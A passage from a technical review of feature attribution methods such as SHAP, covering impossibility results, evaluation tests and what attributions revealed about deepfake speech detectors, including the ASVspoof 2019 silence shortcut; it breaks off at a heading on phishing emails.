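| Rising, with an average score | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Shortening the silence to 0.4 seconds lowers the rising detector's score to 1 and raises the falling detector's score to 3, although the silence has a share of +2 in both. With a threshold of 1.5, only the rising detector's decision changes. The silence also has a share of +2 in the flat detector, but that detector's score does not respond to small changes. In the last row, the share is zero, but the score responds as strongly as in the first row.

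All four shares are correct, but they compare the recording with the background set. A reader who wants to know the effect of a small change needs a comparison with similar recordings.

### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that this problem extends to large models. The theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness is another name for the efficiency axiom. Linearity means that when a model adds up separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's share is what it would get if its own function were the whole model. Interventional SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

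The theorem also needs two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and the background set includes values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. A single such example is enough.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour the user asks about with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

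Suppose a user wants to know whether a score rises or falls with a feature, and decides by a rule that uses only the shares. Let the rule's specificity be its lowest probability of being right about any model with a rising score, and its sensitivity the same for a falling score. The theorem states that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule of this kind has a better guarantee. The same holds for any other pair of local behaviours, such as "responds to the feature" and "does not respond".

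The proof keeps a model the same near the input and changes it elsewhere to give the share any chosen value. For example, raising the first detector's score at 1.0 seconds from 2 to 6 raises the background average to 2 and reduces the share to 0. Lowering that score to −6 instead makes the share +6. In both cases the detector responds to small changes around 0.5 seconds exactly as before.

The theorem shows that two common inferences are not guaranteed to hold for neural networks in general: that raising a feature with a positive share will raise the score, and that the score is insensitive to a feature with a share of zero. As an example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that concluded from Shapley values close to zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trials' survival results.

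But the guarantee concerns the worst model in the class, and training may rarely produce such models, so the theorem does not establish how often the inferences fail in practice. For a linear model, for example, the shares do reveal the direction of every effect. Bilodeau and colleagues first examined very simple models, *f*(*x*) = *axⁿ* − *x*, with *a* drawn from a normal distribution. For a range of background sets, the sign of the share at *x* = 1 differed from the sign of the slope in 25% to 50% of the models.

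They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 inputs per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. They checked how well each feature's share predicted whether raising the feature gave a higher output than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image results are weaker evidence about explanations that people would use, because each feature was a single pixel. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a partly similar result for features inside a network. SHAP values correlated modestly with the size of causal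 effects (0.26 to 0.28) and not significantly with their direction.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on changed inputs instead. Suppose a feature can move by up to *δ*, a change of *ε* in the output matters, and the output never changes more than *L* times as fast as the feature. Testing *n* random values then gives no false alarms and detects a sensitive feature with probability

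1 − (1 − 2*ε*/(*Lδ*))ⁿ

With *L* = 1, *δ* = 0.05 and *ε* = 0.01, five runs detect it 92% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, about 20,000 runs detect it just over 90% of the time, and they take less than four minutes at 100 runs per second. These figures are optimistic because *L* is usually unknown for a real detector and may be large. Even so, an examiner with access to the detector can use the shares to choose which features to test and then test them directly.

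### Irrelevant features with large shares

In another line of criticism, João Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and their colleagues use logic to define which features a decision depends on at all. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. Otherwise it is irrelevant.

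Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give a very small example with two features that are each 0 or 1:

| *x*₁, *x*₂ | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is (1, 1). Fixing *x*₁ at 1 guarantees an output of 1, so *x*₁ is relevant and *x*₂ is irrelevant. If all four inputs are equally likely, the average output is 0.75 with no features present, 1 with *x*₁, 1.25 with *x*₂ and 1 with both. Feature *x*₁ adds 0.25 if it joins first and subtracts 0.25 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0. Feature *x*₂ adds 0.5 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0.25, and the irrelevant feature gets all the credit. Because the two features are independent, the conditional and interventional expectations both give this result.

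Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features. In 61.72% of them, an irrelevant feature had a larger share, ignoring signs, than a relevant one for at least one of the function's 16 inputs. The fault is less common when each input is counted separately. It occurred in about 10% of all combinations of function and input, and an irrelevant feature had the largest share of all in only 0.16%. In one of that 0.16%, the function was a decision tree, and the irrelevant feature had a share of 0.17 while the three relevant ones had −0.12 each.

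These rates don't apply directly to detectors, because a function chosen at random is very unlike a trained network. But *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the fault can occur in yes/no functions with any number of variables. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe a continuous model in which the only relevant feature gets a share of 0 and an irrelevant one gets 0.5.

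*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) attributes this to the value function, which averages over inputs that have no bearing on the decision. In the two-feature example, the outputs for *x*₁ = 0 distort the shares. If both of those outputs were 0 instead, *x*₁ would get 0.5 and *x*₂ would get 0, although the output for the actual input would still depend on *x*₁ alone.

A defender of SHAP can reply that the model depends on *x*₂, since changing it moves the output by 2 whenever *x*₁ is 0. The share of 0.25 reflects this dependence. The examples show that a feature can have the larger share without having mattered more to the decision being explained, but not that such shares are meaningless. People who read a ranked list of features are likely to assume that a larger share means the feature mattered more.

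### Changing the value function

In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé and colleagues propose a remedy that keeps Shapley's formula but changes the value function, so that a coalition is worth 1 if it is sufficient and 0 if it is not. In the example, *x*₁ gets 1 and *x*₂ gets 0. They prove that a feature then gets a share of zero exactly when it is irrelevant. For a numerical score, the analyst must also decide how large a change counts as a different output.

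The new shares contain less information about the score, because they add up to 1 instead of the score and are never negative, so they cannot separate evidence for "spoofed" from evidence against it. They may also be uninformative for a large neural network, where some strange input might change the decision unless every feature is fixed. In that case, only the full set of features is sufficient, and all the features get equal shares.

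Calculating the new shares is also NP-hard, even for some kinds of model whose ordinary SHAP values can be computed exactly and quickly. Marques-Silva and colleagues' program, nuSHAP, therefore checks sufficiency only against a sample of inputs. If no sampled recording matches the explained one on any feature, every feature counts as sufficient on its own. The shares therefore depend on how close a match must be, as conditional shares do.

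Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top of the list. Average overlap ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers to 0.0 on images of handwritten digits. They regard this as evidence against SHAP. The results show that the choice of value function matters a great deal, but we can't tell from overlap which ranking is more useful.

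A version of the remedy that needs less computation uses the ordinary SHAP software to explain whether the decision stays the same. On six small decision trees, the standard software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of 112 inputs, while this version did so for none. However, it adds nothing new for a detector's yes/no decision, because "same decision" and "spoofed" are either the same output or exact opposites, so the shares can differ only in sign.

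### Deleting and inserting features

As Sarpong and Commey point out, no correct attribution is known for a real detector, so researchers rely on indirect tests. The most common is deletion, which removes features in order of their shares, largest first, and records the score after each step. If the ranking is faithful, the score should fall quickly. Insertion starts with no features and adds them in the same order, so the score should rise quickly.

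The earlier example of three cues with shares of 2, 2 and 1 shows that these tests can conflict. Cues A and B have equal shares, so an analyst could rank either one first.

| Order | Scores during deletion | Sum (lower is better) | Scores during insertion | Sum (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3, 0, 0 | 3 | 2, 3, 5 | 10 |
| B, A, C | 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 1, 3, 5 | 9 |

Of the six orders, B, A, C is best for deletion and A, B, C is best for insertion. An estimate with an error of 0.1 could win or lose either test, depending on which cue the error favoured. The tests measure how good a ranking is for one sequence of changes, not how accurate the shares are.

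Deletion also creates unnatural inputs, so a score may fall because of the replacement sound rather than the lost cue. Using the same replacement for the test and the attribution favours methods built on that replacement. Analysts can repeat the test with several replacements and check whether the results agree. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises feature rankings directly for the deletion and insertion curves. This is reasonable if the user cares about those curves themselves, but a good result on them is then no longer independent evidence of faithfulness.

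### Planted cues, retraining and random weights

Researchers can create a known answer by planting a cue. For example, they might add a faint tone to every spoofed training recording, train a detector and check whether the tone receives a large share of the attribution. But the detector may have learned something else, so a low share for the tone is a failure of the attribution only if the detector's score depends on the tone. Researchers have to confirm this by removing the tone and checking whether the score changes.

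*Feature salience* (2026) used watermarked images to test attributions for convolutional image classifiers. It concludes that the attributions depended mainly on how visually prominent a feature was rather than how informative it was for the task. The tests used the software packages' default settings. Other settings might do better, but a user with no known answer to compare with would not know which to choose.

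*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines the correct answer by intervening on the model's features, which may be groups such as image regions or stretches of time. The answer therefore depends on the model instead of the data, but the choice of intervention also determines what counts as important. Removing one feature at a time amounts to leave-one-out, and a test based on it penalises Shapley values for crediting cues that can substitute for each other.

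Retraining avoids the unnatural inputs that deletion creates. The researcher removes the highest-ranked features from all the training and test data, trains a new model and measures the loss of accuracy. However, this tests a different model from the one being explained. If a speech detector relied on silence, a new detector trained without silence might learn to use codec traces and be just as accurate. The test would then wrongly suggest that the original detector had not relied on silence.

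In a randomisation test, which Julius Adebayo and colleagues popularised in 2018, the researcher replaces a network's trained weights with random ones and computes the attribution again. If the result looks much the same, the attribution reflects features of the input, such as the outlines in a picture, rather than what the network has learned. The test is good at exposing bad methods, but a method could pass it by responding strongly to the weights and still give every feature the wrong share.

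### Agreement and stability

Agreement among methods is weak evidence that an attribution is faithful, because the methods can share the same error. For the small ReLU network in the previous section, Deep SHAP, Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP agreed with each other but not with the exact Shapley values, so a majority vote would have selected the wrong values.

The tests also disagree with each other. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compared image attribution methods on eight measures, three of which show this disagreement. The pointing game checks whether the highest-rated point falls on the object in the picture, pixel flipping is a deletion test, and maximum sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly.

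| Method | Pointing game (higher is better) | Pixel flipping (lower is better) | Maximum sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.926 | 6.37 | 0.916 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.789 | 6.05 | 0.735 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.635 | 6.27 | 1.203 |
| Plain gradient | 0.556 | 6.33 | 1.448 |

Of these four methods, LIME is the best at pointing to the object and the worst at pixel flipping. On pixel flipping, the difference between LIME and the plain gradient is within the margin of error, but SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, does clearly better than both. The pointing game assumes that the network should be using the object, so a faithful attribution would fail this test if the network had learned to recognise ships by the surrounding water.

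Stability is desirable in a report because very different explanations for two nearly identical recordings would be hard to defend in court. But an explanation that never changes is useless, and a faithful one sometimes has to change abruptly. Suppose a detector flags recordings whose opening silence lasts between 0.3 and 0.7 seconds. The smallest change that avoids a flag is to shorten a silence of 0.49 seconds but to lengthen one of 0.51 seconds. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a theorem by Hidde Fokkema and colleagues, which shows that attribution methods that vary smoothly with the input can fail to give correct advice near the point where that advice switches. Attributions can also be altered deliberately while the prediction stays the same. *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* (Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski, 2026) shows this for detectors of synthetic music, with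 two attribution methods other than SHAP.

### Whether people decide better

An explanation can pass every technical test without helping anyone. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separated the effect of an AI system's answer from the effect of its explanation. Twenty-seven people solved up to 16 logic puzzles each and earned more for correct answers. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then its explanation, and rated their confidence at each stage. They knew the system had been right about 76% of the time.

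Participants' accuracy improved when they saw the AI's answer and levelled off when they saw the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation. This would be harmful in a forensic examiner, since a court may give more weight to a confident witness. But the study was small, and the explanation always came last, so extra time to think may have contributed to the rise in confidence. People may also respond differently to a list of shares for a recording than to an explanation of a puzzle.

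Explanations other than feature attributions can help with other goals, such as fairness. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) asked 48 people to make parole decisions unaided, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus an explanation based on definitions of fairness. The order of the conditions varied, which reduces the effect of practice on the results. The paper reports that the explanations made decisions fairer.

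An attribution can improve users' decisions without being faithful. If a detector is right 90% of the time and its users only 70%, any explanation that persuades them to follow the detector more often will probably improve their accuracy, even if the shares are random. A stronger study would include many cases in which the detector is wrong and give some participants shuffled shares. If the real shares were useful, participants who saw them would be better at recognising the detector's mistakes than those who saw shuffled ones.

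## What attributions found in detectors of fake speech

Most published SHAP results for speech detectors come from one dataset, ASVspoof 2019. *Explainability by Design* (Pham, Chhibber and Kinnunen, 2026) lists 13 earlier studies of explainable speech detection or source tracing (working out which system produced a fake). Seven of them used SHAP, five of those on ASVspoof 2019. The dataset's flaws, the best known of which concerns silence, therefore affect much of what attributions appear to have shown.

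### The dataset and its silences

The part of ASVspoof 2019 that these studies use contains synthesised and converted speech. Its training set has 2,580 bona fide recordings and 22,800 spoofed ones from six systems (A01 to A06). The evaluation set has 71,237 recordings, with spoofed speech from thirteen systems (A07 to A19). Only two of the thirteen reuse algorithms from the training set, so a detector mostly has to catch fakes made by algorithms it wasn't trained on. The organisers also published the components of every system, so researchers who study explanations still use the dataset.

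*Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2021) explains where the difference in silence comes from. Developers usually trim silence from the training data for speech synthesisers, so synthetic speech tends to start and stop abruptly. A small network given only the length of the opening silence had an equal error rate of 15.1% on the evaluation set. The researchers then trained three larger detectors, each once on full recordings and once on recordings without the silence at either end.

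| Detector | EER with silence | EER without silence |
|---|---|---|
| Residual network | 5.87% | 27.23% |
| Convolutional network | 7.48% | 26.27% |
| Recurrent network | 8.33% | 27.28% |

Without the silence, all three models did worse than the small network that was given only the length of the silence. In another test, removing silence from only the test recordings raised the equal error rate (EER) of a recurrent network trained on full recordings from 7.35% to 35.32%.

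Some of this increase may come from losing legitimate evidence. Müller and colleagues point out that a real pause contains faint background noise, which a synthesiser may imitate badly. *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (2023) separated the content of silence from its timing by blanking the silent stretches but keeping their length and position. Detectors could still catch some synthesised speech from the proportion of silence alone, and the content of the silence also helped them detect converted speech.

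*Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* tested whether the silence cue carries over to another dataset, using small classifiers each trained on one of the twelve layers of a general speech network. Trimming only the test recordings raised the EER on ASVspoof 2019 by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on the layer. The effect also varied by attack, with the EER rising by 16.7 to 24.3 points for A10 and falling slightly for A17. On In-the-Wild, which includes celebrity deepfakes, classifiers for three of the layers did better on unaltered recordings if their training data had no silence at the ends. They had apparently learned something from the silence in ASVspoof 2019 that did not hold elsewhere.

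All of these researchers established the shortcut by changing recordings and measuring errors. None of them needed an attribution.

### The first SHAP study, 2021

In 2021, Ge, Patino and colleagues explained two detectors that take a spectrogram as input. PC-DARTS is a very small network, with about 100,000 adjustable weights, and an automated search chose its structure. 2D-Res-TSSDNet has about ten times as many weights. Ge and colleagues treated each point of the spectrogram as a feature, so four seconds of sound had roughly 250,000 features. They estimated each feature's share with Deep SHAP, then averaged the shares over all frequencies or over time, because maps of the individual points were too sparse to read.

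They reported three kinds of result:

- For one recording, PC-DARTS relied mostly on the intervals without speech.
- For another recording, the same detector again relied mostly on non-speech, while 2D-Res-TSSDNet relied more on speech.
- For a spoofed recording, 2D-Res-TSSDNet found support for "bona fide" at 0.5 kHz and much stronger support for "spoofed" at 0.6 kHz.

Ge and colleagues say they chose these recordings to show what the tool could reveal. They mention seeing many other narrow-band differences but give no counts, so the examples show that such patterns occur but not how often. They also did not test whether removing the non-speech intervals changed the score.

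The choice of background recordings also limits the results. Each recording was compared with a background of 20 others from the same class, either bona fide speech or the same attack. The shares therefore explain how a fake differs from other fakes made by the same system. If a fake scores 4.2 for "spoofed" and the 20 others average 4.0, the shares add up to only 0.2. A flaw that all 21 recordings have in exactly the same form gets a share of zero, even if it is the reason the detector catches them all.

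The contrast between the two detectors is the most useful result because it shows that a finding about one detector may not apply to another with similar accuracy. The contrast may come from the detectors' inputs rather than their size. PC-DARTS received the spectrogram on a logarithmic scale, where halving the loudness of a faint noise changes the input as much as halving the loudness of a vowel. 2D-Res-TSSDNet received plain magnitudes, where changes in a faint noise are tiny. PC-DARTS could therefore use pauses more easily.

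The examples did not show whether the database or the detectors caused the reliance on non-speech, or why some attacks were hard to detect. Several earlier studies had also reported reliance on non-speech, so this result supported an existing suspicion.

### Six attacks, 2022

A second study by Ge, Todisco and Evans, *Explainable deepfake and spoofing detection* (2022), examined the attacks rather than the detectors. They used GradientSHAP to explain how two detectors, one that takes the raw waveform and one that takes a spectrogram, classified 100 recordings from each of the six attack systems in the training set. They then looked at the attribution maps and listened to the recordings to find recurring flaws.

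| Attack | Type | Highlighted in the waveform | Highlighted in the spectrogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| A01 | Neural synthesis | Vowels | Low frequencies, first half second |
| A02 | Neural synthesis | One dominant vowel | Low frequencies, above 6 kHz, "s" sounds |
| A03 | Neural synthesis | Vowels, more sparsely | Low frequencies |
| A04 | Joined pieces of recorded speech | Non-speech, starts and ends of speech | All frequencies, clicks |
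| A05 | Voice conversion | Starts of speech, vowels | All frequencies, especially vowel resonances |
| A06 | Voice conversion | Audible distortions | Low frequencies |

The table suggests that neural synthesisers leave their flaws in vowels and that most attacks leave some flaws at low frequencies. Ge and colleagues suggest that such similarities may help explain why detectors trained on a few attacks also catch others. But four of the study's design choices affect how far these conclusions hold.

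GradientSHAP multiplies the slope of the score by each feature's change from the baseline. The baseline here was all zeros, so that change is the feature's own value. If the score is equally sensitive to two samples of a waveform, and one has a value of 0.5 and the other 0.005, the first gets a share 100 times as large. Vowels are the loudest part of speech, and most of the energy in speech lies at low frequencies, so vowels and low frequencies would tend to stand out even if the detector were equally sensitive to everything.

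Ge and colleagues then displayed only the highest 0.2% of the values. A three-second recording has 48,000 samples, so the display keeps 96 of them, which together last 6 milliseconds. This strengthens the bias towards loud sounds and hides evidence spread thinly over many samples. For example, if the 96 displayed samples each had a share of 0.01 and the other 47,904 each had a share of 0.0001, the displayed samples would contribute 0.96 in total and the hidden ones 4.79. Ge and colleagues say that removing the highest-valued samples had a dominant influence on the output, but they do not report those experiments. They also estimated each share from only 20 random draws, and the most extreme values in a noisy estimate are often extreme partly by chance. They fixed the random seed, so the same errors appear every time.

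The third choice was to train a separate detector for each attack, using only bona fide speech and fakes from that attack. This made recurring flaws easier to find, but the results may not hold for a general detector. A detector trained only on A01 fakes can use any difference between them and bona fide speech, whereas a general detector may rely instead on differences that several attacks share. The explained recordings also came from the training set, so the maps may partly show what the detectors had memorised.

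Ge and colleagues kept only the positive Shapley values, those that favour "spoofed", so a vowel with evidence for both classes looks the same on their maps as one with evidence only of forgery.

These choices weaken some findings more than others. The result for A04 is more convincing than the results for vowels, because quiet intervals stood out despite a baseline and a cut-off that favour loud ones. The same is true of the result for frequencies above 6 kHz in A02. The result for the first half second of A01 may just reflect the silence shortcut again, as Ge and colleagues recognise, because A01's recordings have shorter opening silences than genuine ones. The finding about low frequencies is the least secure, because speech energy alone could produce it for every attack.

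Ge and colleagues acknowledge that matched training is impossible in practice because nobody knows in advance which system made a fake. They had begun to apply the method to the thirteen attacks in the evaluation set, where they found recurring flaws even harder to identify.

### Whole datasets, 2025

In *What Does an Audio Deepfake Detector Focus on?*, Grinberg, Kumar and colleagues (2025) were the first of these groups to replace visual inspection with measurements over whole datasets. They explained the predictions of Wav2Vec2-AASIST, a modern detector that combines a large pretrained speech network with a smaller classifier. Its EER was 0.2% on ASVspoof 2019 and 10.8% on In-the-Wild.

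They compared Deep SHAP, GradientSHAP, Grad-CAM and their own method, GATR. Grad-CAM weights the activations of one layer by the gradients of the score. GATR combines gradients with attention maps, which record how much the network uses each moment of the recording when it processes another moment.

Deep SHAP and GradientSHAP gave conflicting explanations of the same detector. For one genuine recording, Deep SHAP assigned most of the importance to non-speech, while GradientSHAP assigned most of it to speech. The two methods differed in the same direction across ASVspoof 2019.

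The different baselines alone could explain this disagreement. GradientSHAP used a baseline of zeros, so quiet moments could get only small shares. Deep SHAP used 20 genuine training recordings, so a pause in the explained recording may coincide with speech in a background recording, which makes the change from the baseline large. Running both methods with both baselines would separate the effect of the baseline from that of the estimator, which this comparison cannot do.

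Grinberg and colleagues then ran a version of the deletion test. They replaced the highest-rated samples in each recording with noise, raising the share replaced from 10% to 90%, measured the EER at each share and calculated the area under the curve. They repeated this with the lowest-rated samples. They also used PartialSpoof, a dataset of recordings in which only some stretches are fake, and measured how much of each map's importance fell on the fake stretches.

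| Method | Masking the highest-rated samples, ASVspoof 2019 (higher is better) | Masking the lowest-rated samples, ASVspoof 2019 (lower is better) | Masking the highest-rated samples, In-the-Wild (higher is better) | Importance on fake stretches, PartialSpoof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradientSHAP | 24.22 | 6.72 | 42.41 | 40% |
| Deep SHAP | 15.44 | 10.64 | 39.80 | 45% |
| GATR | 14.56 | 2.22 | 25.75 | 44% |
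| Grad-CAM | 9.89 | 7.14 | 32.78 | 42% |

GradientSHAP was clearly the best at finding samples whose masking worsens the detector's performance. But it was also the only method that scored genuine stretches above fake ones in the partly faked recordings.

#### How both results can hold

Masking shows which samples affect the score, while the test on PartialSpoof shows whether the samples rated important are the forged ones. The results can differ because a genuine sample can also strongly affect the score.

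The treatment of negative values makes such a split more likely. Grinberg and colleagues set all negative shares to zero, as they say both earlier studies did. The remaining numbers no longer add up to the score, and this can reverse a comparison between two stretches. In the following invented example, a partly faked recording scores 4 for "spoofed", and the baseline scores 0.

| Samples | Share | After setting negatives to zero |
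|---|---|---|
| Genuine stretch, group 1 | +6 | 6 |
| Genuine stretch, group 2 | −6 | 0 |
| Fake stretch, group 1 | +3 | 3 |
| Fake stretch, group 2 | +1 | 1 |

The original shares sensibly give the fake stretch 4 and the genuine stretch 0. After the change, the fake stretch still has 4 but the genuine stretch has 6, so the map appears to highlight the wrong place. Yet the map does well when tested by masking. If the detector adds up its evidence and noise has the same effect as the baseline, masking the highest-rated group lowers the score from 4 to −2, while masking the whole fake stretch would lower it only to 0.

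Positive and negative shares are likely to alternate in this way in a raw waveform, where neighbouring samples can push the score in opposite directions. Grinberg and colleagues did not test this explanation, but one could do so by adding up the signed shares within each stretch and then comparing the totals. Alternatively, the detector may respond to the genuine stretches, for example because they contrast with the fake ones. In that case the map would be faithful, and the test would penalise it wrongly.

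GradientSHAP's preference for genuine stretches was also slight. Grinberg and colleagues report how far fake and genuine stretches lie above or below each method's average importance, scaled so that the method's largest deviation is 1. For three of the methods, fake stretches scored about +1.00 and genuine ones −0.70. For GradientSHAP, the signs were reversed. Deviations from an average must cancel out over the whole dataset, so about 41% of the time must be fake. If importance were spread evenly over time, about 41% of it would therefore fall on fake stretches. GradientSHAP put 40% there, and the best method put 45%. None of the four located the forgeries well by this measure, although 51% of GATR's highest-rated moments fell on fake stretches.

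#### How much the comparison supports GATR

Grinberg and colleagues chose GATR for the rest of their analysis because it did best on most of their measures. GATR was their own method, and some of the measures may favour it. Grad-CAM and GATR rate short frames of sound, whereas the SHAP methods rate single samples. If the highest-rated 10% of samples are scattered, masking them puts noise throughout the recording, while masking 10% in blocks leaves the rest intact. This would help the SHAP methods when high-rated samples are masked and hurt them when low-rated samples are masked. But scattering probably doesn't fully explain GradientSHAP's success, because the gap between its two masking results was also the largest, at 17.5 against 12.3 for GATR.

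Other measures test whether the detector's decision stays the same when the recording is multiplied by the map. On ASVspoof 2019, it stayed the same in 99.8% of cases with GATR, 95.9% with GradientSHAP and 88.2% with Deep SHAP. But a map of all 1s would score 100% without explaining anything, because it would leave the recording unchanged. Smooth maps also have an advantage, since they mostly change the volume gradually, while maps that vary from sample to sample distort the sound.

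Grinberg and colleagues used GATR to check the earlier claims about speech sounds on both full datasets. Software divided each recording into speech and non-speech, and then into vowels and consonants.

| Recordings | Most important | Least important |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine, both datasets | Non-speech | Not the same in both |
| Spoofed, ASVspoof 2019 | Quiet speech, as at the start of a word | Non-speech |
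| Spoofed, In-the-Wild | Loud speech | Quiet speech |

For spoofed speech, unstressed vowels mattered most on ASVspoof 2019, followed by consonants. On In-the-Wild, all kinds of vowel mattered about equally and consonants mattered least. These results support a weaker form of the 2022 idea that vowels contain much of the evidence, but the importance of quiet speech does not carry over from one dataset to the other. The results depend on GATR being faithful, but they are still better evidence than a few selected recordings because they include every recording in each dataset.

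### Named parts of a synthesiser

A map of vowels and pauses does not explain how somebody made a fake. King describes identifying the algorithm behind a recording as an initial step towards an explainable detector, because the detector could then give a reason such as "this came from conversion system X". Chhibber, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *An Explainable Probabilistic Attribute Embedding Approach for Spoofed Speech Characterization*, applied Shapley values to features of this kind. Their system works in four steps:

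1. An existing detector converts the recording into 160 numbers.
2. Seven small networks use these numbers to estimate which components produced the speech. One estimates the type of duration model, for example, and another the type of waveform generator.
3. The seven networks output 25 probabilities in total, one for each option found in the training attacks. A decision tree uses them to label the recording as bona fide or spoofed.
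4. Shapley values divide the tree's output among the 25 probabilities.

The tree was 99.7% accurate with these 25 probabilities, the same as with the original 160 numbers. *Towards Explainable Spoofed Speech Attribution and Detection* (Mishra, Chhibber and colleagues, 2025) extended the work with other classifiers. The best was naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent. Its EER was 0.22%, the same as the original detector's.

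Using the readable features caused almost no loss of accuracy, but the two studies differed on which options had the largest shares. In the first, they were linear predictive coding (a way of encoding sound), joining pieces of recorded speech, and having no speaker model. In the second, they were a feed-forward duration model and two kinds of conversion model, none of which were in the first list. The studies used different classifiers and different recordings, the first from the development set and the second from the evaluation set. Chhibber and colleagues also found that, even with the same data, the tree changed slightly from one training run to the next, and they averaged the shares over five runs. The shares show how one particular classifier uses the 25 probabilities, and other classifiers can use them differently and work equally well.

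The feature names are also more general than the evidence behind them. According to the component list in Pham and colleagues, A03 is the only training attack with a feed-forward duration model, A04 the only one that joins recorded pieces and A06 the only one with linear predictive coding. A large share for "feed-forward duration model" may therefore mean only that the classifier detects a resemblance to A03. A03 is also the only training attack with a feed-forward conversion model, so these two features almost always rise together. How credit is divided between them then depends on how the classifier happened to learn and on how the calculation treats dependent features.

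Most attacks in the evaluation set contain components that are not among the 25 options. For instance, A10 has an attention-based duration model, but the duration network can only assign probabilities to the types in the training attacks. These probabilities must add up to 1 even for genuine speech, which no synthesiser produced. Mishra and colleagues conclude that duration and conversion modelling play a substantial role in detection, but the shares support only the narrower conclusion that the classifier relies on the outputs of the networks trained to recognise those components.

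Pham and colleagues replaced SHAP in their own system with importance scores from the Kolmogorov–Arnold network they use to trace the source of a fake. The network learns a separate curve for each connection between a feature and an output, and the scores are based on how much each connection's output varies. Across 50 features, the ranking by these scores had a correlation of 0.72 with the SHAP ranking, which they regard as broad agreement. But the correlation was below 0.5 for attacks A01, A06, A09, A13 and A17, and it was −0.71 for A18. An examiner with a recording from A18 would get nearly opposite rankings from the two methods, with no known answer to show which is better.

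*WaveScat* (2026) applied GradientSHAP to a different set of features, which describe how the energy in a sound varies at fast and slow rates. It used 1,000 recordings, half of them fake, and averaged the results over time. The overall shape of the spectrum and the fastest and slowest variations had the most influence. Averaging over time gives a stable ranking of features but removes information about whether the evidence came from speech or silence.

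Named features can also come directly from phonetics. Warren, Olszewski and colleagues (*Pitch Imperfect*, 2025) built a detector from six measurements of the voice, such as its average pitch and the irregularity of its vibrations. Its EER was 24.7%, in the middle of the range for four baseline detectors on the same data. They explained it with attention weights, which show which moment in a recording was most influential but do not divide the influence among the six measurements. Shapley values could divide it exactly, because six features form only 64 coalitions.

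### What changed in practice

The main change in practice concerns silence and came from experiments that altered recordings. The 2021 challenge included hidden test sets without non-speech intervals, and the leading detectors did worse on them. A follow-up analysis, *ASVspoof 2021* (2022), compared removing the non-speech at the two ends of each recording with removing the gaps between words. Trimming the ends made the fakes much harder to detect, so the ends contained more of the information that detectors had been using.

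Many researchers now trim silence before training. Pham and colleagues call this step essential, citing Müller and colleagues' experiments and a later study of shortcut learning. When Pham and colleagues rebuilt the earlier source-tracing system with trimmed recordings, its balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over all attacks) was 84.4%, compared with the 90.2% that Mishra and colleagues reported. They also added artificial distortions to the training data, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from trimming the silence.

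Newer data still need checking. *ASASVIcomtech* (2024), which describes an entry in the ASVspoof 5 challenge, examined the delay before speech begins in each recording of the new dataset. Most training recordings start with speech immediately. Those with a delay are either genuine or from only two of the attack types, so a detector could again learn to use the delay. The development recordings have almost no delay, so testing on them would not reveal the problem.

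The SHAP studies had a smaller effect, and none of those described here reports a detector that became more accurate because of an attribution. They did supply hypotheses, such as the importance of vowels, that Grinberg and colleagues could test on whole datasets. They also revealed differences between detectors that error rates do not show. More recently, *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues, 2026) attributes scores to internal speech representations, then masks the identified cues to check that the detectors get worse without them.

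## What attributions found in detectors of phishing, fake images and objects

SHAP studies of speech detectors produced useful hypotheses but no better detector. Attribution studies of other detectors mostly follow the same pattern, though they set up the Shapley game differently. The players are words in an email or patches in a photograph. An object detector outputs many boxes at once, so an analyst must first choose which output value to divide among the players.

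### Words in a phishing email

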